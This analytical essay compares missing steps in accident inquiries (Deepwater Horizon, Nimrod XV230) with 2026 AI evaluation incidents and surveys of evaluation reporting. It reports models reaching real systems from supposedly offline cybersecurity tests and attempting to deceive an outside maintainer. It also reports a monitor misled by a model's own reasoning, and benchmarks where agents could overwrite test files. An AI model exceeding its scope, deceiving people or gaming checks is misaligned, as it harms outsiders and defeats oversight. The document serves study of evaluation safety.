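On 20 April 2010, Transocean's drilling rig Deepwater Horizon was finishing work on BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. Another rig would later prepare the well for production, so the crew had to seal it and leave. Part of the job was to replace thousands of feet of heavy drilling mud with seawater. The weight of the mud helped hold back the oil and gas. Once that mud was gone, the cement at the bottom would be the only physical barrier in the well.

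A negative pressure test checks whether that cement holds. The crew lowers the pressure inside the well and watches it. If the pressure rises again, or fluid keeps flowing out, something is leaking in. No other test at Macondo checked the bottom cement. To use the test safely, a crew needs to know how much fluid to expect, which readings mean failure, and what to do if the test fails.

The plan for sealing the well lacked all of this. The *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011), by the legal team of the US national commission on the disaster, traces the plan's drafts day by day. The draft that BP engineer Brian Morel circulated on 12 April omitted the test. Ronnie Sepulvado, one of BP's supervisors on the rig, noticed and told Morel to add it. On the day of the accident, another BP supervisor, Bob Kaluza, left the test out of a briefing, and Transocean's manager on the rig noticed the omission.

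However, nobody added the details missing from the step itself. Later versions of the plan gave the timing of the test but no instructions for interpreting it, and the drilling-fluid contractor's final procedure called for a negative test without further detail. BP, Transocean and the industry as a whole had no standard procedure for the test, and one independent expert had to look in an academic text to find a description.

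The plan had passed an undemanding regulatory review. BP applied for a permit on 16 April, and the Minerals Management Service, then the federal regulator, approved it in less than 90 minutes. Its rules did not require a negative pressure test, so its staff had no criteria for judging BP's description of one. The Chief Counsel's team found no evidence of any formal risk analysis within BP, although the plan changed at least four times in nine days. When Morel emailed colleagues to ask whether anyone had a problem with setting the upper cement plug unusually deep in seawater, the answer was "Seems ok to me." The crew first saw the final version at 11 a.m. on the day of the accident. That version put the test at a different point from the one the permit seemed to describe, and BP had not asked the regulator to approve the change.

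That afternoon the crew released the pressure in the drill pipe three times, and each time it rose again, finally to 1,400 pounds per square inch (psi). The second release let out about 15 barrels of fluid. A calculation would have predicted three to five, but nobody had done one. According to BP's witnesses, a senior member of the Transocean crew attributed the pressure to a "bladder effect", in which heavy mud above a rubber seal pushes on the fluid below it. Every industry expert the Chief Counsel's team asked said there is no such effect.

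The crew then repeated the test on the kill line, a separate pipe into the same well. The pressure there stayed at zero for 30 minutes, and the crew accepted this as a pass even though the drill pipe still showed 1,400 psi. Because both pipes led into the same well, their pressures should have matched. Something had probably blocked the kill line, possibly a thick fluid the crew had pumped in to separate the mud from the seawater. The crew went on replacing the mud, and the well blew out that evening, killing 11 people.

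The gap came to wider attention only after the blowout. A reviewer could have found it earlier by asking which reading would count as a failure. Kaluza later told BP's investigators, "We didn't talk about what if the negative test fails." Other BP supervisors routinely calculated the expected pressures and volumes before such a test. If BP had asked one of them to write down their method before reading Morel's plan, comparing the two would have shown what the plan lacked.

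The crew also departed from the written plan, which from 14 April called for the test to use the kill line. They ran the first test on the drill pipe, and it detected the leak. They then switched to the kill line, partly because the permit named it, and that test missed the leak and falsely reassured them. An auditor who compared the rig's log with the permit would have had grounds to object only to the test that detected the leak.

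Written criteria might not have saved the rig. The Chief Counsel's team considered the readings unambiguous, and an interim report from the National Academies attributed the accident to the decision to proceed despite repeated signs that the cement had failed. The people who explained away the 1,400 psi reading might also have explained away a written limit. But BP's second supervisor, Don Vidrine, reportedly questioned the reading for so long that the crew found it funny. A written limit would have given him a stronger basis for objecting than his sense that the number was odd.

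### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, fuel had touched something hot enough to ignite it, in a part of the aircraft that the crew could not reach and that had no fire protection system.

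The Nimrod had a safety case, a document meant to show, hazard by hazard, that an aircraft is safe to operate. BAE Systems had drawn it up with a project team at the Ministry of Defence. It listed the danger of fire around a duct that carried hot air from the engines as hazard H73. Someone needed to assess this danger and then decide what to do about it, but nobody had properly assessed it.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, found that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified" (quoted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*). Hazard H73 was both, so the two groups overlap, and the total share of unfinished hazards was between 40% and just under 70%.

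The safety case passed review anyway. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the ministry's team and the independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ, the misleading impression that the task was complete and ready for sign-off. An endorsement based on that impression added little to BAE Systems' own word. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*) and found significant failures by all three organisations.

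The fire and the inquiry exposed the unfinished work, but anyone with the list of hazards could have found it earlier, without any knowledge of aircraft, by counting the entries marked "open". A rule against signing a safety case with open hazards would have stopped the approval, although an engineer would still have had to examine the duct and recognise the danger.

Such a rule can also lead people to close entries without doing the work. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* describes how Haddon-Cave criticised a culture of "paper safety" in the armed forces and wanted shorter, clearer safety cases. Haddon-Cave noted in *Nimrod Review* (2009) that the ministry accepted 80 of the inquiry's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

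### Gaps in the document and failures to follow it

The three accidents are not equally good examples of a specification gap.

| Case | What the document lacked | What people had written down but did not carry out |
|---|---|---|
| Mars Polar Lander | In the software requirements, any instruction to disregard early sensor signals | The sentence about sensor data in the system requirements |
| Deepwater Horizon | Expected readings, criteria for a pass, and a plan for a failed test | The instruction to use the kill line, in the first test |
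| Nimrod XV230 | Little that mattered here, since the hazard was on the list | The assessment of H73 and of many other listed hazards |

Deepwater Horizon is the clearest example of a missing step. The plan included a negative-pressure test, but the criteria for judging the result were missing from the plan, the permit and every company manual, so comparing these documents would not have revealed the omission.

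The classification of the Mars Polar Lander case depends on which document counts as the specification. A tester who checked the program against the software requirements would have found that it conformed, while one who used the system requirements would have had at least a chance of seeing that it did not. The result of auditing the eleven-step isolation sheet also depends on the criterion chosen, but at Lockheed Martin both documents belonged to the same project.

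The Nimrod case was mainly a failure to finish listed work, which a conformance check could have caught. It is therefore weak evidence that such checks overlook missing steps, although people often cite it as a failure of safety review in general. It more closely resembles the Mars Polar Lander case in that QinetiQ, like JPL's 50 experts, came from outside the team that had done the work but relied on that team's account of it.

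### The objection from hindsight

After an accident, the missing step looks obvious. Sean Grimsley, a commission investigator, asked why experienced men had "talked themselves into believing" that the Macondo test had succeeded, according to The Hill's *Gulf spill investigators wonder why rig workers didn’t raise alarm over test*. The question is fair, but only someone who knew about the blowout would word it that way. At the time, the crew had a reading they could not explain, a colleague who said such readings happened all the time, and a second test that showed no apparent problem.

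The leg test of June 1997, Sepulvado's reminder and the "open" label on H73 partly answer this objection, because they date from before the accidents and hindsight cannot have altered them. They show that somebody already had the relevant knowledge or had marked the work as unfinished, but not that the warning stood out at the time. JPL's board later considered 33 ways in which the lander could have failed. Experts working through a similar list before the landing would have had no particular reason to distrust the answer on touchdown signals more than the others.

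A second difficulty is that inquiries do not count procedures that had similar gaps but never led to an accident. There must have been many in offshore drilling. A BP employee told the Chief Counsel's team that negative pressure tests could differ on every rig, and Transocean's crews learned them through general work experience. The rig that drilled the first part of the Macondo well had run its own test there in yet another way, without a blowout.

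Suppose that crews test 10,000 wells with no written criteria, that the cement leaks in 100 of them, and that crews misread the test at five of those 100, which then blow out. Investigators will study the five blowouts and find that the crews had no written criteria each time. They will not study the other 9,995 wells, where crews had none either. The inquiries would look the same whether written criteria would have prevented four of the misreadings or none, so they cannot show how much the missing criteria mattered.

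NASA tried to address this problem by examining successes as well. Its *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) compared three successful missions with three failed ones, including Mars Polar Lander. Two of the successes, Mars Global Surveyor and Pathfinder, had experienced managers and rigorously followed sound principles, such as testing a craft the way it will fly. The failed missions did too little testing.

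But the missions also had different budgets. The lander and its sister craft together cost about $190 million to develop, slightly less than Pathfinder alone, and the team thought they were underfunded by at least 30%. Six missions are too few to separate the effect of poor testing from that of a small budget. Deep Space 1, the third mission to succeed, did so despite a mixed record on the same principles. The team also knew which missions had failed when it judged how well each had followed the principles, and its summary does not compare how many requirements were missing from each mission.

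While looking for possible causes, JPL's investigators found a second flaw in the lander's software, one that probably did not cause the accident. If the radio receiver failed during the descent, the software was supposed to switch to a backup after a set time without commands. But after landing, it did not start the timer until a first command had arrived, which was impossible with a broken receiver. This flaw had passed the same series of walkthroughs. Tests that ran through the landing could not reveal it because they always sent the lander a command afterwards. A later sequence of commands would in most cases have switched the receivers anyway, and JPL's board thought it unlikely that the receiver had failed.

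Two such flaws in one spacecraft suggest that the touchdown problem was not a freak event. But the project was underfunded, and investigators had searched it unusually hard, so the two flaws are weak evidence of how common such flaws are elsewhere.

Case reports are better at disproving general claims, because one well-documented example is enough. Mars Polar Lander disproves the claim that reviewers will find a missing requirement if the review is well attended, has minutes and closes its action items. Sepulvado's reminder disproves the claim that reviewers cannot notice what is absent. Case reports can also show how a gap passes from one document to the next, and others can sometimes check this without relying on the investigators' judgement. For example, anyone with the lander's software can send it a brief touchdown signal and see whether it cuts the engines at 40 metres, regardless of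 what happened on Mars.

To learn how common such gaps are, researchers would have to examine successful projects just as closely. They could compare Pathfinder's system requirements with its software requirements, sentence by sentence, and count what its engineers left out.

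## Incidents in the testing of AI systems

Most of the public evidence on the AI tests that went wrong in 2026 comes from posts by the organisations that ran them, rather than from drafts and minutes like those in the accident inquiries. The posts describe what happened in some detail but include much less about what anyone had written down beforehand.

### Tests that were meant to be offline

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, then searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which Claude reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

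The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which testers hide secret text on a simulated network and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Irregular, a start-up that tests models for several developers, had built the environments. Anthropic stated in every prompt that the model was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were online because of what Anthropic calls "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". Neither company knew this until the search.

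Like the label on a supply line, the statement in the prompt recorded what Anthropic thought about the network. One test of the connection would have shown that the statement was wrong.

The posts don't establish whether the protocol lacked a step requiring that test. There may have been a written step that nobody carried out, or somebody may have tested the wrong machine. Anthropic says that carefully validating all internet access paths beforehand would have helped, which implies that nobody validated them carefully, but not that nobody had instructions to. The best evidence is Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which admits that the company had relied largely on the configuration of the environment and lists "processes for verifying that a sandbox is sealed" among the further protections it had needed. (A sandbox is an isolated computing environment.) So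 Anthropic itself probably had no adequate process of this kind, but Irregular may have had one.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* announces a clearer process for documenting each test's set-up and agreeing on it with customers. The old process was presumably unclear, but Irregular does not describe it.

Neither company has stated whose job it was to check the isolation. Anthropic writes that it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, which commits it to repairs but does not identify who had the task. OpenAI, whose models got online through the same evaluator, blamed a "testing-environment misconfiguration" in a post that Willison (2026) quotes. The New York Times' *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?* attributes the error to Irregular. Irregular acknowledges a human oversight in choosing a fictional company name that matched a real web domain, but says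 only that network access was "unintentionally made available".

The two companies also describe the instructions differently. Irregular says that in one of the tests the model received the target's name and internal addresses. Anthropic says that none of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. Both can be true, since a prompt can identify a target without ruling out other systems.

Waiting for a visible incident was a very slow way to discover the open connection. According to Irregular, the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, testers would need at least 30,000 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. A single attempt to reach an outside address would have revealed the connection, because an open connection is present in every run.

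### How far the open connection explains the behaviour

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misbehaviour by the models, because the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise. In September, it withdrew part of that judgement. It still believed the incidents would not have happened on an isolated network, but now also blamed recklessness and biased reasoning.

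The most worrying case involved a model called Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the outputs it had received during the test, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of these outputs to come from real systems. During the test, the model clearly recognised evidence that the systems were real in its written reasoning for only about 1% of its actions.

A clearer prompt may not be a sufficient remedy. Anthropic replayed parts of the run with a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. The original runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so a limit stated at the start could be much further back. Such a limit might still work better than these figures suggest, since the replays began when the model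 was already close to doing harm, but relying on it while leaving the connection open would be risky.

Anthropic identifies one definite gap in its own tests of how models behave. Before these incidents, it had never tested models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no intended solution within its scope.

Once Anthropic built such a test, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. This figure is probably higher than it would be in a fixed environment, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Still, the behaviour was easy to produce when a test included the right conditions. Anthropic could design those conditions only because it had seen the incidents, and it expects that other gaps remain.

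### The transcripts that the search missed

Anthropic began its search and stopped all cybersecurity tests on 23 July, and had found the three incidents by the next day. It had reviewed 141,006 runs, six of which were involved in the incidents. The audit covered only a chosen set of runs, and that set was incomplete.

To save time, Anthropic had used an "agentic search", in which an AI agent does the searching. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which brought the total to seven runs. This incident happened in January and the earliest of the first three in April, so the first search had also made the problem appear to start about three months later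 than it did.

An auditor has to choose which records to examine before reading them, and this audit covered runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have obtained internet access. But the fault under investigation was that people had been wrong about which machines were online, so a list based on the same beliefs could have contained the same error. Anthropic does not explain exactly how the search left the transcripts out, so this is a risk of the method, not an established cause. Experiments have also found that models are weak at finding omissions, which may have affected the search. In any case, reading the 141,006 transcripts more carefully would not have revealed an incident that was not in them.

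METR did not find the missing set, but preparing the records for METR required compiling the list again for a different purpose, and the second list was more complete.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them (about 2%) for traces of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This is a better way to choose what to read, because a web address in a log is evidence of a connection even if everyone believes the machine was offline. The scan found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. It could still miss a run that left no trace of internet access.

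Finding all four known cases is only limited evidence that the scan detects most incidents. A scan that detected only half of all such incidents would still have a 6% chance of finding all four. With 95% confidence, the result rules out only detection rates below about 47%. This calculation also treats the four cases as a random sample, but Anthropic knew about them when it designed the scan.

When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about half. The monitor had relied on the account it was supposed to check, as QinetiQ did in the Nimrod case. The wider scan found the Mythos 5 incident despite this reasoning, but a different, more persuasive transcript might mislead it.

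According to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, Irregular described the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta incidents as the same environment issue and declined to say whether the issue had affected other clients. Anthropic and the other developers can each search only their own transcripts, so only Irregular can list all the runs that used the faulty environment.

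The companies' accounts also imply that different sets of tests need checking. Irregular traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, while Anthropic says that its first three incidents each involved a different scenario. Irregular may be describing only the incident its post concentrates on, the one with the matching company name. But if the fault affected several scenarios, checking only the one Irregular identifies would leave the rest unexamined.

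Anthropic had also scoped a security effort too narrowly earlier that year. In April it began hardening security across the company, which included blocking outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default. Anthropic says this work missed evaluations, especially third-party ones. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but usually it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random 10% sample of transcripts would have had about a 48% chance of missing all seven of these runs.

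### A test with intended internet access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately left the network open during a cybersecurity challenge so that models could download tools, as a human attacker could. Its staff had switched off the developers' misuse filters for the same reason. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of the challenge with seven models. In 10 runs, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, including attempts to deceive the maintainer of an open-source project. The maintainer refused the harmful code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July 2026, and staff ended all the runs within an hour.

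A check of the connection would have been no help here. It would have shown that the network was open, exactly as planned. The fault was in the limits that the plan set, and AISI is fairly specific about what they lacked:

- Nobody had told the models not to act against outsiders through the open internet or not to deceive people. AISI had not thought it clear that models with safety training needed such instructions.
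- Staff had accepted the risk of internet access for earlier, weaker models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough.
- No monitoring system was watching the test itself as it ran. General security monitoring raised the alarm.

These are specification gaps, and AISI's account directly supports them. The decision about internet access is the same kind of gap as the second feed in the isolation example, because in both cases the conditions changed but the written plan stayed the same.

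A reviewer could have found one of the gaps by comparing the cybersecurity testing protocol with those for AISI's other evaluations. The institute says it already used fine-grained network controls in all of those, but the cybersecurity tests had none.

A short supervised trial might also have exposed the problem. Two of the 19 actions came from a single run with an OpenAI model. The other 17 came from Mythos 5, which acted outside its limits in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. At that rate, ten independent runs would have a 90% chance of including at least one such run. But the runs were not fully independent, because some models found and used accounts and other material that earlier ones had left behind. The first ten might have looked safer than later runs.

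Missing limits do not fully explain the incidents. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the model to conclude that it had to exceed its scope to solve the task. In others, the model exceeded its scope even though it had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended.

### The changes each body announced

| | Anthropic, for itself and outside testers | Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
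| Network | No internet access by default, and a check of the configuration before every evaluation | Systematic revalidation of evaluations before each run | A specific justification for any internet access, and fine-grained controls |
| Limits on the model | Targets, permitted actions and network boundaries in every prompt | A documented set-up agreed with the customer | Limits set in advance on what a model could do outside its task |
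| Solvable tasks | Confirmation before a run | None announced | Extra checks that the intended route works |
| Monitoring | Live monitoring that alerts a person and ends a run that goes out of scope | Better log monitoring and more manual review | Live monitoring that can flag or block actions |

AISI is also auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. The agreement covers an initial eight weeks and gives METR access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

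Anthropic now wants testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). If somebody has left the connection open, the claim is false but the instruction still applies.

Under Anthropic's published rule on isolation, the configuration "should be verified before every evaluation begins". The rules apply to outside testers, who presumably do the verifying, but Anthropic does not say who signs off on the result or whether Anthropic itself sees the evidence. Those are important details to leave open after a misunderstanding between two companies. Irregular's plans are vaguer still. Woodward, an outside critic quoted in The Record, objected that they have no dates, named owners or criteria by which others could verify the improvements.

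### Two earlier reviews of test methods

The first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2023) published in September of that year, set rules for testing models for dangerous capabilities. A year later, Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) summarised the company's first review of how well it had followed them. The review found four shortfalls:

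- Anthropic finished one set of evaluations three days late.
- It replaced some placeholder tasks without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring.
- Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- Tests in one domain were not designed to establish the policy's "6x scaling buffer", a safety margin for further growth in the models.

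The delay was the easiest problem to find and probably the least important. The missing elicitation matters more, though Anthropic judged that the risk of a substantial underestimate was low and said it would track such omissions from then on.

Anthropic changed the policy in response to the other three shortfalls. It extended the testing interval from three months to six, clarified the passage about placeholder tasks, and noted that its techniques could not yet give confident predictions about the buffer. It is reasonable to correct a rule that nobody can follow, and Anthropic says that the extra three days made the tests better. But an auditor who compared the same tests with the new policy would have reported fewer failures. Readers of later compliance figures therefore need to know which version of the policy the figures refer to.

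In 2025, OpenAI had outsiders review its method for testing an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, before releasing it. Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, so OpenAI planned to train the model for harmful uses itself and measure whether it reached the "High" level of dangerous capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. OpenAI gave the reviewers a draft of the method, details of the training data, and transcripts from a trial on another model.

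METR (2025) made 17 recommendations to OpenAI and marked six as urgent. One was to separate refusals from failures, since a model that declines to answer can score as badly as one that can't. Others were to state what resources the imagined attacker had, and to recheck a test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols. An earlier version of that test had overestimated performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version. By METR's count, OpenAI carried out five of the six urgent recommendations and part of the sixth.

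The sixth recommendation was that OpenAI give clear criteria for classifying a model as High. Such criteria are the decision rule in an evaluation protocol. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement. It later said that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives an indicative threshold for one troubleshooting test, the 80th-percentile expert score of 36.4%, but no rule for combining the results of different tests. An outsider can check the scores but not whether OpenAI drew the right conclusion from them.

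Across all the outside reviewers, OpenAI received 22 recommendations and acted on 11, including nine of the 12 urgent ones. It gave reasons for declining the other three, none of which was among METR's six:

- It did not apply a best-of-several-attempts method to every test, because it had partly tried this elsewhere and expected little gain.
- It kept the laboratory protocol test as part of its assessment, because dropping it would have left a major gap.
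- It did not run a proposed comparison of refusals by open and closed models, because closed models already refused few of the harmless stand-in tasks.

METR says that OpenAI reported adopting nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR's own table adds up to eight. The difference may be the recommendation on criteria, which OpenAI lists as implemented and METR lists as only partly addressed.

OpenAI had also limited the reviewers to recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain, so they could not recommend a necessary test that would take two months. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR says its conclusions did not change, but at OpenAI's request it removed a passage about the criteria for High capability that referred to differences between the draft and the published method.

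## Surveys of AI evaluation reports and benchmarks

The outside reviewers of OpenAI's method saw drafts and transcripts from one company. Surveys cover many more evaluations but mostly rely on what testers have published. Researchers draw up a list of items, check each report or benchmark against it, and count the missing items.

### What the reports leave out

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 reports on advanced models that developers and outside evaluators published between 2023 and 2025. It scored each report on nine items, giving 2 for comprehensive information, 1 for minimal information and 0 for none. Three items apply to the whole report: its assumptions, its limitations and the justifications for its methods. The other six are who did the evaluation, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, the integrity of the process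 (including how the evaluators were selected and paid), and what review the work received.

The average score was 0.86. Reports scored highest on limitations (1.30) and on what the evaluators had tested (1.25), and lowest on integrity (0.15) and access (0.35). Only three of the 20 reports addressed integrity at all, and those mostly described the contracts of people who supplied human scores for comparison. No report stated what would make its findings out of date, such as substantial further training of the model.

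Staufer and colleagues also examined 21 laws, standards and company policies. Only two covered reporting on evaluators' access and resources, and eight covered integrity. An auditor checking a report against most of these documents would therefore have no grounds to object if it omitted either topic.

STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard, is much more detailed but covers only tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. It has 28 criteria, some of them alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied it to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed of spring 2025. For each test they marked every criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or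 not satisfied, and they invited the companies to dispute the results.

The Claude report satisfied at most 11 of 23 criteria for any one test, even counting partial credit, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. The o3 report satisfied 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Every report failed the same seven criteria, without earning even partial credit. The missing items included an example question, a full account of elicitation, and the results that would have led the company to a different conclusion. METR had asked OpenAI for something very similar to the last of these when it recommended clear criteria for classifying a model as High.

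All three reports came out before STREAM, so a blank does not mean a company broke a rule it had accepted. Many of the blanks would also be easy to fill by copying from another company's report, since each of the other 16 criteria was at least partly satisfied by at least one report.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, used software to count on a far larger scale. They collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For each combination of model, benchmark and metric, the software looked for the basic settings needed to rerun the test: the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the maximum output length. Tests of agents also need an evaluation plan and stated limits.

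At least one of these settings was missing in 96.5% of the combinations. The length limit was missing in 95.6% and the temperature in 93.9%, so at least 93% lacked both. None of the records for agents included the plan or the limits. For 180 model-benchmark pairs with published results from both the developer and an outsider, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

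Missing settings make it hard to explain conflicting scores. In 94 of 181 groups of results where different organisations reported the same metric, the scores differed by more than the 5% threshold that Reuel and colleagues set. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the threshold does not allow for sampling error. But without the settings, a reader cannot tell whether a difference comes from chance or from how the organisations ran the model.

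Another headline figure, that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation on a 28-field list, needs more caution. Many of those fields come from "benchmark cards", summaries that another program generates from published material, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching card. The median benchmark therefore almost certainly had no card, and its blanks partly reflect what the software had processed. One field, on whether anyone still maintains the model or benchmark, was empty in every case. The software does not extract that information, so developers have to submit it themselves.

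### How to interpret a blank

A blank in an evaluation report may mean that the tester deliberately left out a detail or forgot to record it. *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers*, a guide from the EvalEval Coalition, treats an undisclosed detail as "a claim deliberately not made", which goes further than the evidence supports. Reuel and colleagues, whose project the guide describes, allow for both possibilities.

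Information missing from one document sometimes appears in another. Meta published both a paper and a shorter model card for Llama 3 in July 2024. Staufer and colleagues gave the paper an average score of 1.11 and the model card 0.78. The paper had more on the evaluators, the methods and the limitations. Both documents describe the same release, so much of the difference probably comes from how much of the testing each one reports.

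The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed progress but not how the model compared with experts. Reed and colleagues found expert scores in other publications and added them to the chart. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. On one of the six, a virology test, the comparison was unequal because the experts had faced a harder format than the model.

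A report can also include an item and still mislead. In its report on o3, OpenAI stated that it had used a version of the same virology test in which the model picks a single answer. In that format, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, later retested both models in a format that requires picking every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier format had probably hidden the improvement. SecureBio published its recommended format only after the o3 report, so OpenAI's choice was not careless. A survey that recorded only whether the report named the format would still have missed the problem.

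Staufer and colleagues state that they scored the reporting, not the quality of the evaluations. Under their rules, a report earns full marks for review if it discloses that nobody reviewed the evaluation and justifies this. A report on a carefully reviewed evaluation scores zero if it doesn't mention the review.

### Benchmarks that reward the wrong thing

When a benchmark is public, readers can often run a missing check themselves. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) does this for several widely used tests of AI agents. Its checklist covers whether an agent needs the relevant ability to complete the tasks, whether the scoring recognises success, and whether the benchmark's developers report its weaknesses. Zhu, Jin and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks, giving one point for each item satisfied, and ran experiments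 to investigate the problems they found.

Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in their tasks, seven had flaws in their scoring, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. The individual score sheets show that nine lacked a plan for updating the tasks, nine lacked any measure of statistical significance, and nine lacked the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing.

The last of these items shows how a reader can infer whether an unreported check was run. In τ-bench, an agent handles requests from customers of an airline or a shop. The paper doesn't mention testing an agent that does nothing, but this test may have been run and left out. Zhu and colleagues ran it, and the do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% passed by an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some tasks involve requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket,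 and for these tasks the scoring checks only that the database has not changed. Seeing that result would have given the authors a strong reason to change the scoring, so they probably had not run the test.

The paper on BIRD, a benchmark for writing database queries, also doesn't report whether a do-nothing agent was tried. Such an agent scored 0% on BIRD, so in this case the omission hid no fault.

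Other experiments revealed errors in both directions:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Agents could overwrite the files that tested their work | An agent could score 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench | The test inputs varied in their values but not in their shape or memory layout | Scores for correct code were about 31 percentage points too high |
| OSWorld | Live websites had changed since the benchmark's release | One leading agent's score on the browser tasks was 28 points too low |
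| CVE-Bench | The scoring looked for an attack command in a log without checking that the database had run it | Scores were about 33 points too high |

CVE-Bench was not among the ten. Zhu and colleagues had helped to build it and used the checklist to repair it.

These results are much stronger evidence of faults than a low checklist score, because the researchers demonstrated the faults directly. The results do not show how common such faults are in AI testing generally, because the ten benchmarks were popular and open to inspection. Their developers may also have corrected some of the errors since.

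This method also requires access to the tasks and the scoring code, which developers often keep private for tests of dangerous capabilities. Reed and colleagues suggest that a developer that cannot publish its elicitation methods should share them with an independent third party, which could then state publicly whether the work followed good practice. Readers would have to trust that third party, but they would not be relying on the developer's word alone.

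SWE-bench Verified shows that a point on a checklist can mean little. The benchmark gives agents real software faults to repair and tests the repairs. Zhu and colleagues gave it the point for having verified test cases, although they noted beside the score that the benchmark's paper mentions no verification process. People had checked the tests by hand, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge in their main text, but earlier research had still found that agents could pass about 5% of the tasks with an incorrect repair.

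In one such task, a function for fitting curves failed when values were missing from its two columns of data. An agent's repair handled each column separately and would stop with an error if one column had more missing values than the other. The repair still passed, because the test only removed values from the same rows in both columns.

The tests can also be too strict. According to *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI announced in February 2026 that many of the tests it had audited rejected correct solutions. So manual checking had left some tests too lenient and others too strict.

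### What the lists themselves lack

A survey is a conformance check against the researchers' list, so it can find an omission only if the missing item is on that list. Comparing two of the lists shows how much this limitation matters.

| Item | STREAM | Zhu and colleagues' checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version of the model | Yes | No |
| Elicitation methods | Yes | No |
| Human scores for comparison | Yes | Yes |
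| Score of an agent that does nothing | No | Yes |
| Whether the agent can get at the answers | No | Yes |
| Whether the test machine can reach the internet | No | No |

Some of these differences are reasonable, because STREAM is for reports on particular models and the checklist is for benchmarks that many people will use. But a report on an agent could satisfy every STREAM criterion without revealing that a do-nothing agent gets a high score. A benchmark could also satisfy the whole checklist and still produce a misleadingly low result if a tester didn't try to elicit the model's capabilities.

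The last row of the table is the step that mattered in the 2026 incidents, when models reached real systems from machines that Anthropic believed were offline. Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, satisfied all ten of the checklist's items on task design, but a tester could still run it on a machine with an open connection and get the same score. The checklist is meant to ensure accurate scores, not containment, so anyone who used it as a safety check would miss the open connection.

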